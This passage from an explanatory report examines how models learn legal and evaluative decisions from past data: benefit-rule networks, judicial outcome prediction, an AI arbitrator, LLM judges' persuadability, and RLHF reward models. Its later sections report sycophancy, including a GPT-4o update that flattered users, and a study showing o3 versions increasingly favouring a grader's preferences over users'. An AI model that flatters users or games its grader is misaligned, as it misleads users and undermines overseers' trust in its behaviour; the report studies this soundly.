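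200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

| Conditions the network checks | Ineligible claimants accepted | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

A network can thus be right 99% of the time without applying a third of the law. On test cases where each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, the three networks' accuracy fell to 72–77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so the three had not fully learned even those four.

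Bench-Capon next trained new networks on cases of this harder kind. The two that learned successfully scored about 98% on the harder test, and their outputs now depended on age and distance. They still put the age limits at 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65. They scored 99% on the original test, as the first networks had, so that test could not show which networks had learned the rules better.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. It also measured accuracy on test sets in which only age and sex, or only distance and type of patient, decided the result.

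| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, may fail several conditions | 99% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000, may fail several conditions | 99.8% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 2,400, fail only one condition | about 96% | about 86% | about 86% |
| 50,000, fail only one condition | over 99% | about 98% | about 97% |

The networks improved more from 2,400 well-chosen cases than from twenty times as much ordinary data. When the researchers reduced the benefit's eligibility rules to the two difficult conditions and removed the irrelevant details, the networks learned both conditions almost perfectly. They could therefore represent the rule, but the ordinary cases seldom required it.

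The remedy is a problem for anyone hoping to discover a rule from decisions, because a developer must already know the conditions to construct cases that fail only one of them. Real records may already contain similar cases. Bench-Capon points out that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real claimants might fail only one or two conditions, and by a small margin. This assumes that claimants have some idea of the conditions.

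Steging and colleagues found the same weakness with a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways, and trained networks on about a third of the combinations. The networks were right in 98–99% of ordinary test cases. The law requires payment only if the act can be attributed to the person, but when only this condition was missing, the largest network still predicted that payment was due 87.5% of the time.

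Other learning methods also left gaps. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) lists several that researchers tried on the hospital benefit. One produced accurate rules that never mentioned contributions. Another did much better after an expert explained why six cases had come out wrong, which gave it reasons that the labels lacked. It then recovered the rules almost exactly, apart from a slightly wrong distance.

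Tools that show which facts influence a model can correctly identify the relevant facts even when the model combines them wrongly. Steging, Renooij and Verheij found in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (2021) that this can happen even when the model is accurate. Targeted training can help, even when data are scarce. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), the same researchers used cases generated from legal experts' account of the right to a fair trial, and found that specially designed training cases improved both the models' accuracy and the soundness of their reasoning.

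### What a prediction can tell a judge

Bex and Prakken argue that a judge should not treat a model's predicted decision as the normal one, to be departed from only for a special reason, even if the model's predictions have been right 80% of the time. Judges often look at what their colleagues have done in similar cases, on the assumption that a decision most of them would make is probably right, and it is tempting to use a model in the same way.

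The 80% figure describes a whole class of cases, but the judge is deciding one case and knows much more about it. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn of 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows nothing else should expect red. But if the person who filled the urn says he put the red balls in first and never shook it, a ball from the top is probably blue.

Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 100 court cases. It gets all 70 of the clear cases right and 10 of the 30 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it is wrong in two-thirds of the hard cases. A judge has to think a case through to find out whether it is clear or hard, and by then she no longer needs the prediction.

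A developer could reply that many models give a separate probability for each case. Bex and Prakken answer that these probabilities can be badly wrong. Lera and colleagues' results weaken this answer somewhat, since their model's most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were nearly always correct. But such forecasts were rare, and even an accurate one leaves out any information that the judge has and the model lacks.

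Another reply is a comparison with medicine, where doctors may consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken reject the comparison because the doctor and the program do the same task, and a laboratory can check both diagnoses. A judge decides a case, whereas the model predicts the decision. If the model predicts a judge's legal error, the prediction counts as correct.

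Using predictions to make courts more consistent has a similar problem. If every judge had to follow the same model, identical cases would always get identical decisions. The model's accuracy would also rise to 100%, even if it repeated errors learned from old judgments, because its predictions would determine the outcomes.

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken ask whether judges should always follow a model if research showed that doing so led to fewer mistakes than studying every detail. A bank can sensibly limit its losses by lending according to statistics about groups of customers, even though an individual customer would want it to consider her own circumstances. Bex and Prakken think courts face the same choice between fewer errors in the long run and justice in the individual case, and they consider it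 a matter of legal policy. If policymakers chose fewer errors, they see no objection in principle to relying on the model. But most legal procedures aim at individual justice and require judges to consider the particulars and give reasons. A judge who merely took the prediction into account might lose the benefit, since nobody knows how to combine it with everything else she has learned.

The two aims conflict less than the bank example suggests. A claimant cannot know in advance whether a judge will handle her case well, so she also benefits from a low error rate. And the argument for studying every detail holds only if judges use the details well, which New York's bail judges apparently did not. Researchers could use court attendance to count those judges' mistakes, but for most judgments, a court would need independent legal experts to review a sample of cases to learn whether the model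 reduced errors. Those reviews would be normative labels.

Bex and Prakken conclude that a judge can use only the legal reasons a system gives and should ignore its predicted decision. That rules out models that rely on correlations between words and outcomes. Judges cannot yet rely on systems that produce fluent legal reasoning either, because researchers have rarely checked whether the reasoning is sound. Medvedeva notes that some researchers score it by how many words it shares with a real judgment. A narrower tool may be more useful, such as one that Kapoor and colleagues describe at the US Social Security Administration. It flags draft decisions that refuse benefits without addressing one of the claimant's medical problems. An official can check this against the file without knowing how often the tool is right.

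### When the law changes

A model that predicted past cases accurately can also be wrong about the next one. Bex and Prakken point out that relying on its past accuracy means assuming that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds and that the mix of cases will stay the same. New judges, precedents and statutes can break these assumptions. Testing a model on later cases, as Lera and colleagues did, can reveal gradual changes that have already happened, but not the effect of a law that has yet to come into force.

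Suppose the minimum age for women in Bench-Capon's benefit rises from 60 to 65. Every decision in the archive follows the old rule, so a model trained on them will keep predicting awards for women aged 60 to 64, however large the archive is. If these women are 2% of claimants, the model's accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, and an office that monitors only overall accuracy may not notice.

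Officials' new decisions will eventually correct the model if they still decide the claims, but if the model decides them instead, it can keep applying the old age limit indefinitely. An office with normative labels could ask a reviewer who knows the new law to reassess the old files of women aged 60 to 64 under the new rule, even before anyone has decided a claim under it.

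## AI arbitrators and judges: drafting decisions from past awards or from the law

Outcome-prediction models usually aren't used to decide cases, but since November 2025 software has been drafting decisions in real disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, offers this service for arbitration, a private alternative to court in which two sides agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding.

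The American Arbitration Association (AAA) first offered its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA has since added commercial disputes. Both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator.

### From submissions to a signed award

The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes a service in which each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on that too. A human arbitrator edits the list of issues and gives feedback on the software's analysis of each one. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises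 and issues. The parties don't see the analysis or the draft.

The developers of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, including the arbitrators' reasoning, and refined it with examples labelled by experts (*AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025). They also wrote a library of legal prompts (standing instructions for a language model).

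The past awards are a descriptive target, because they record what arbitrators decided. The legal authorities in each file are closer to a normative target, since the software is supposed to apply them. The expert labels could be normative, if the experts wrote how an issue should have come out, or factual, if they marked details such as where a contract sets a deadline. The AAA didn't specify in its two announcements what the experts did.

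The American Arbitration Association (AAA) judges its AI arbitrator mainly by how closely it matches human arbitrators. It promised to benchmark drafts against expert judgment, and its technology chief said the goal was a system that can "emulate human judgment". The AAA's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* presents the system's resemblance to experienced arbitrators as a strength. But St George's medical school also had a program that closely matched its experts. According to the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the developers restrict the system to chosen documents and have it look up sources before it writes. That should reduce invented citations, but if most past arbitrators misread a standard contract clause, it won't correct the error.

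Outsiders would struggle to find such a misreading. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) points out that awards are often confidential, so the training data may be incomplete or selective, and may favour certain clauses or industry practices without anyone outside the institution knowing.

The published results concern speed and cost. The AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. *International Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives a more optimistic AAA projection that a case that normally takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a reduction of 40–50%. The AAA's page for the service has no figures on accuracy or the number of cases. In February 2026 Akin Gump was still waiting for reliable data on the quality of awards, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes the tool's use as limited.

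Another law firm, Travers Smith, would like to know how often human arbitrators confirm or overturn the drafts. A high confirmation rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators don't check them carefully. The difference can matter legally. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect overreliance in an award without obvious signs such as made-up citations.

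### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In the *Judge AI* experiment, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in a study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case came from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, which differed in whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The outcome measured was the share of decision-makers who upheld the lower court in each version.

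| | Lower court followed precedent | Lower court departed from precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | a | b |
| Unsympathetic defendant | c | d |

The design separates the two influences:

effect of precedent = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

effect of sympathy = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

For someone who cares only about precedent, a and c are 100% and b and d are 0%, so the effect of precedent is 100 percentage points and the effect of sympathy is zero.

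GPT-4o came close to this pattern, since precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the original research had behaved similarly, but sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent mattered less to them. The human results rest on few decisions. If the 31 judges were spread evenly over the four versions, each version had only about eight.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the language model Claude write and then lightly edited, describes these attempts. They told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, and it mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and its answers still followed precedent. In this case, GPT-4o would have been a poor guide for Holmes's bad man, who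 wants to know what the court will do.

The summary attributes this tendency to the model's architecture, but failed prompts can't show that. Posner later gave a simpler explanation in a lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Language models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons in judicial opinions, and judges moved by sympathy rarely say so there. A model trained on those opinions can therefore fail to learn how judges actually decide cases.

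Past awards may still teach the AI arbitrator such habits. An award contains the reasons and the result, and its account of the facts may reveal which side seemed sympathetic. If arbitrators tend to favour small subcontractors over large developers, a model trained on enough awards could learn to do the same, even though no arbitrator ever admitted to it.

### Following the law or missing a discretion

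Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that the model falls short. They reason that if experienced judges are better than students, a model that resembles students lacks something judges have learned, such as a sense of when precedent would produce an unjust result. In the lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges.

This inference is weak, because judges can be better than students overall and still have some worse habits. New York's bail judges, for example, misjudged risk in consistent ways. Judges also don't sympathize with everyone equally. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants but not with Black ones.

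Whether a defendant's character should influence a judge depends on what the law lets the judge consider. If the judge must decide on appeal only whether the defendant's acts meet the definition of a crime, his likeable character is irrelevant, and it is a mistake to be moved by it. At sentencing, the same character may be a proper reason for mercy. The experiment can't show whether the judges were mistaken, because it measures what moved them and not whether it should have. Independent lawyers could provide normative labels by saying what ought to count in this appeal before they see any of the results.

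In a later experiment that allows a cleaner comparison, Posner and his collaborators gave judges and AI models a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which place's law governs a dispute, for example when a driver from one state causes a crash in another. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Misreading the facts is not a use of discretion, so the models were better at this task. We can't infer from this result what the models would do where the rules leave a real choice.

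### Hard cases and persuasive advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on cases of that sort. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. They take a dissent as a sign that competent experts can disagree about the answer.

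A good judge should listen to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis had four language models of varying skill write 1,200 arguments for the two sides. They then gave 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with different settings) the facts of a case and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. Chance decided which advocate argued for which party, so an advocate who won much more than half the time must have been swaying the judge. For a pair of advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ times, they define

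persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 when both win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

All 20 judges were persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The table shows five of them. The first column of figures is for each judge's most one-sided pairing of advocates. For the next column, the researchers reran trials with the two sides in reverse order. For the last, they had each judge decide without any arguments, then gave it the case again with a single argument for the side it had ruled against.

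| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Changes its decision after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano probably couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. The other two columns show that its decision depended heavily on who spoke first and that almost any one-sided argument changed it. The larger Gemini, GPT and Claude models seem to have had views of their own. But Claude Sonnet switched 55% of the time, instead of 11%, when the researchers showed it its earlier decision and then argued against that decision in the same conversation.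 Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire in training. They think it does much less harm when two sides argue, because there is no single user to agree with.

A judge can be right to be swayed by a better advocate, who may raise a point the judge had missed. The researchers looked for this by having a model argue against itself, with only one side seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so legal content matters to some extent.

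The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so those reversals are noise. An institution could easily detect some of this noise by running each case in both orders and sending the case to a person if the results differ.

These findings are compatible with the models' perfect record on choice of law, since clear rules leave less room for an advocate or the order of the arguments to affect the decision. According to Akin Gump, the AAA at first limited its tool to low-value cases without complex facts or law, and drafts should be more stable in such cases. But when two companies take a dispute as far as an award, each may have a reasonable case, so the drafts could still vary. Suttle and Lillis did not test the AAA's system.

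### Whether a correlation can be a reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they never make a mistake. The argument begins with two imaginary creatures. One, a Martian, knows the position of every particle and can predict the exact ink marks a human judge would put on paper. The other, a "syntax monster", predicts the same text from word patterns in earlier texts. Suppose people replace their judges with these creatures, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

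When Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. That explains where the ruling came from but doesn't justify it. A human judge's reason, even a bad one, is at least an attempt to justify the ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems of the present type, however advanced, also decide by correlation and so can't give the kind of decision a good legal system requires.

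One reply comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks that an AI judge needs only to state reasons that support the result, whether or not they produced it. The monster's text includes such reasons, in a full legal opinion as persuasive as a human judge's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that in many cases several results could be justified, and that one becomes right partly because it came from a defensible process. A process can claim this authority if its reasons led to the result, but not if it found them afterwards.

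This answer works best for cases like the split appeals. It is weaker when the rule determines the result, as when a claimant is plainly too young for a pension, because then the result is right whatever process reached it. Human judges, too, may write opinions to defend a conclusion they reached in some other way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that we may suspect this of people, but says that we can be certain of it with AI.

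That certainty can be challenged. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if changing a step in the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning has at least some influence on it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably say that the steps are also products of correlation. But if a description at that level disqualifies the model, it is not obvious why a description of a judge's brain cells doesn't disqualify the judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi responds that conscious human reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to activity in its circuits. Anyone who rejects that difference has much less reason to accept the argument.

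Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally named as winner the party that its own reasoning had gone against. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. This is a practical problem that doesn't depend on a theory of mind, because a losing party who appeals by attacking the stated reasons may be attacking something that had no effect on the outcome.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) criticises a more modest use of language models, by judges who want to know what a legal text means. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom is among the judges who give legal words their ordinary meaning, and he suggested that models trained on everyday language could help to find it.

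Pruss and Allen reply that someone must still decide how much context to put in the question, and this choice can determine the answer. They accept that judges might become more consistent if they all used the same prompt and model, but argue that developers would then make the value judgments, which would be harder to see. Supporters of the method have checked it against a survey of 2,800 people about which objects count as vehicles. Pruss and Allen point out that these supporters tried different prompts until the answers resembled the survey's, which means the supporters had already decided what the correct result was.

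Their main objection is that asking what most people think a rule means, and then treating the answer as the law, replaces a court's judgment with a poll. This would apply even if the forecast of public opinion were perfect. In this report's terms, it uses a descriptive target where a normative one belongs. The objection is stronger for statutes than for Newsom's insurance policy, because it is sensible to ask what an ordinary customer would have understood a contract to mean. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related complaint that supporters of AI interpretation haven't explained what turns words on a page into a legitimate act of interpretation.

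The AAA would reply to all these critics that a human arbitrator makes the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers a similar safeguard and argues that the draft is unnecessary if the human reviewer thinks the whole case through again, and that the award lacks a proper basis if the reviewer doesn't. This argument overlooks the time that a good summary saves. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi also warns that an overworked reviewer will be tempted to sign whatever the machine has written, and Gorer cites research on "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong.

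### When drafts become training data

If arbitrators do tend to sign the drafts, and the developers later train the system on the resulting awards, the system will be learning partly from itself. Suppose that a certain kind of delay claim divides arbitrators, and that 60% of them, deciding alone, would find for the builder. The software drafts an award for whichever side won more of these claims in its training data. Arbitrators adopt the draft without real thought in a share k of cases and decide the rest for themselves. Let h be the share they would decide for the builder on their own, and let D be 1 if the draft favours the builder and 0 if not. The builder's share of the new awards is

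k·D + (1 − k)·h

With k at 80% and h at 60%, builders win 92% of the new cases. A developer who looked at these awards would see almost complete agreement on a question that still divides arbitrators.

Suppose a court ruling then changes the law, so that arbitrators deciding on their own would find for the builder only 10% of the time. Builders still win 82% of new cases, and a model retrained on those awards keeps drafting decisions in favor of builders. Under these simple assumptions, the error never corrects itself if k is above one half, because the unexamined drafts alone make up a majority of the awards.

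The loop is milder if the drafts favour each side as often as the training data do. D is then the builder's share in the previous round, so with k at 80% the share falls from 60% to 50%, then to 42%, and approaches 10%. The drafts therefore delay the correction without preventing it. A system that reads the new court ruling in the parties' submissions could adjust at once if it gave the ruling more weight than the old awards.

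Predictive policing has a further source of feedback, because officers mostly record crimes in the places where a program sends them. An urn of coloured balls is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which represent one recorded crime in each of two districts. Someone draws a ball at random, and a patrol goes to the matching district and finds a crime, so the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Although the two districts are equally dangerous, the share of red balls settles at a figure that depends on the early draws, and every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If patrols find crime even slightly more often in one district, that district's share eventually approaches 100%.

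The police can break this loop by giving each recorded crime a weight of one divided by the chance that a patrol was there. A crime in a district that gets 80% of the patrols then counts as 1.25 crimes, and one in a district that gets 20% counts as 5. On average, the extra patrols no longer inflate a district's record.

Arbitration differs because every case that ends in an award leaves a record, whichever side the draft favoured. The AAA's records could still be skewed, because both sides must agree to use its service. If builders came to think the drafts favoured property owners, they could refuse to use it, and their disputes would be missing from its records.

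For arbitration, the loop is still a prediction. Gorer says it could reinforce existing patterns over time but doesn't report that it has, and the AAA hasn't said in its announcements or FAQ whether later versions will learn from awards the software drafted. The evidence is better for the first half of the loop, in which recommendations change decisions, as they did for Cowgill's recruiters and for federal judges under the sentencing guidelines.

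Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the way software presents its output affects how judges use it. The AAA could, for example, have arbitrators write a provisional decision before they open the draft. It could also pick some cases at random and have arbitrators decide them without a draft. It could then use those awards to estimate h, and compare them with the rest to measure how much the drafts sway arbitrators. Awards made without a draft would also be safer training data, though they would still contain any mistake that most arbitrators make on their own.

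## Reward models: learning from what raters choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a likely source of the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis saw in their AI judges. In this stage of training, people called raters read a user's message and two possible answers, then pick the better one. The developer then trains the language model to write the kind of answer raters pick.

A model writes far too many answers during training for people to rate them all. So the developer first uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer.

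### From choices to scores

The usual method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to message x, the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₀ is

P(y₁ over y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)])

The predicted chance that raters choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Suppose raters choose answer A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit these choices, and the formula predicts that raters would choose A over C 88% of the time, even if no rater has compared them.

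The reward model scores both answers, and training applies the usual imitation learning penalty to the probability that the formula gives the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Over many choices, the penalty is lowest when the gaps between scores match how often raters preferred each answer. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

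The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, but also penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximize as

average score − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how strongly training favors a high score. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

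This can make the model almost always give an answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose a user states a false belief. The original model agrees with the user 20% of the time and corrects them the other 80%, but 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10. Raising β has much the same effect as lowering the temperature of the chess models.

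### Why guidelines don't make the target normative

Many developers give raters guidelines, and a rater who follows them is trying to judge which answer is correct under a rule. But the training data cont

ain only the rater's choice, just as the records in the invented benefits office contained only what the officer did with the rule. Training penalizes the reward model for failing to match that choice, and the guideline isn't used to calculate the penalty. If 70% of raters overlook an exception in the guideline, a reward model that also overlooks it gets a lower penalty than one that applies it correctly.

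If someone competent checked raters' choices against the guideline and corrected them, the reward model would be trained to predict what raters should choose under the guideline. But some raters have had little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and notes that OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its researchers.

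### Measuring raters' discretion

Judges have discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. Buyl and colleagues argue that raters have the same discretion with less supervision, and they propose ways to measure how raters use it. They studied two public collections of human choices: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers and each principle, they asked GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better, and allowed it to say neither. Each pair then falls into one of three groups:

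- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts.

A rater's arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose the answer that the principles opposed. Conflicts between principles show which ones raters put first. For every two principles, the researchers counted how often the rater's choice agreed with one against the other, then weighted each principle using the same formula that turns choices into scores. If raters side with "reject cruelty" against "be helpful" in 73 of 100 conflicts, that suggests a weight one point higher for "reject cruelty".

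The last measure, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

| | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, Peking data | Discrepancy with raters, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with raters, Peking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
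| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama language model before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama language model after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral language model before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral language model after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
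| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

Anthropic's raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, though no principle won every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

The reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did and were somewhat less arbitrary. Imitating the raters would produce this pattern if some of their arbitrary choices were random noise and most raters shared the rest.

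The language models trained against these reward models ranked the principles very differently from the raters. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. But both language models were about as far from the raters' rankings before training as after it, so the training hardly changed their rankings. The researchers also measured the rankings by asking each language model to choose between two answers, whereas RLHF trains a model to write answers. A model could learn to write what raters like without learning to judge other answers as they do.

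"Arbitrary" may also be too harsh a word for the raters. A rater who went against a consensus may have had a good reason that is missing from the 21 principles, such as clarity. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if the other 20 don't favor either response, and GPT-4o may have misapplied that principle. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness is close to zero because the test compares GPT-4o with itself.

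In the Peking data, raters also judged separately which response was more helpful and which was safer. The safety ranking differed from the general preference ranking by 32.1%, and the helpfulness ranking differed from it by 25.6%. Asking raters a different question therefore changed the priorities more than replacing the raters with a reward model did.

### Errors that raters share

Early studies found that raters favour agreeable and long answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

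Newer reward models still have some of these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including some of the highest-ranked. They took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

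The bias towards length has partly reversed. The oldest of the five reward models still favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training against a reward model can still make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer from the model Qwen3-8B grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words) under a standard training method. A method that accounts for length kept the average at 1,178 and improved the answers about as much or more.

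Reward models can add to raters' biases by exaggerating slight tendencies in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data behind four reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the reward models' preferences with the majority view of three people. The models and the majority disagreed in 39.4% of cases overall and in more than half of the cases about jargon or vagueness. For flattery, the models favoured the exaggerated answer about as often as people did, so that bias seems to be inherited from raters.

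Shapira and colleagues traced how such a bias reaches the language model. For each of many messages containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the messages, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each message and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer was sycophantic on the messages where agreement had scored higher, and the less often on the others.

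OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

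Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI relied on the trial and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The trial was a weak check because it measured whether users liked the model, which the new reward also measured.

### Models that side with the grader

A capable language model may also learn that a process, called the grader, is scoring its answers, and start to aim for a high score instead of what its developers want. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency by changing what models believed about their grader.

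They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and similar documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it

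where the style is the one that the first copy's grader rewards. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents set the two parties against each other because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. They also never described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed little over the run.

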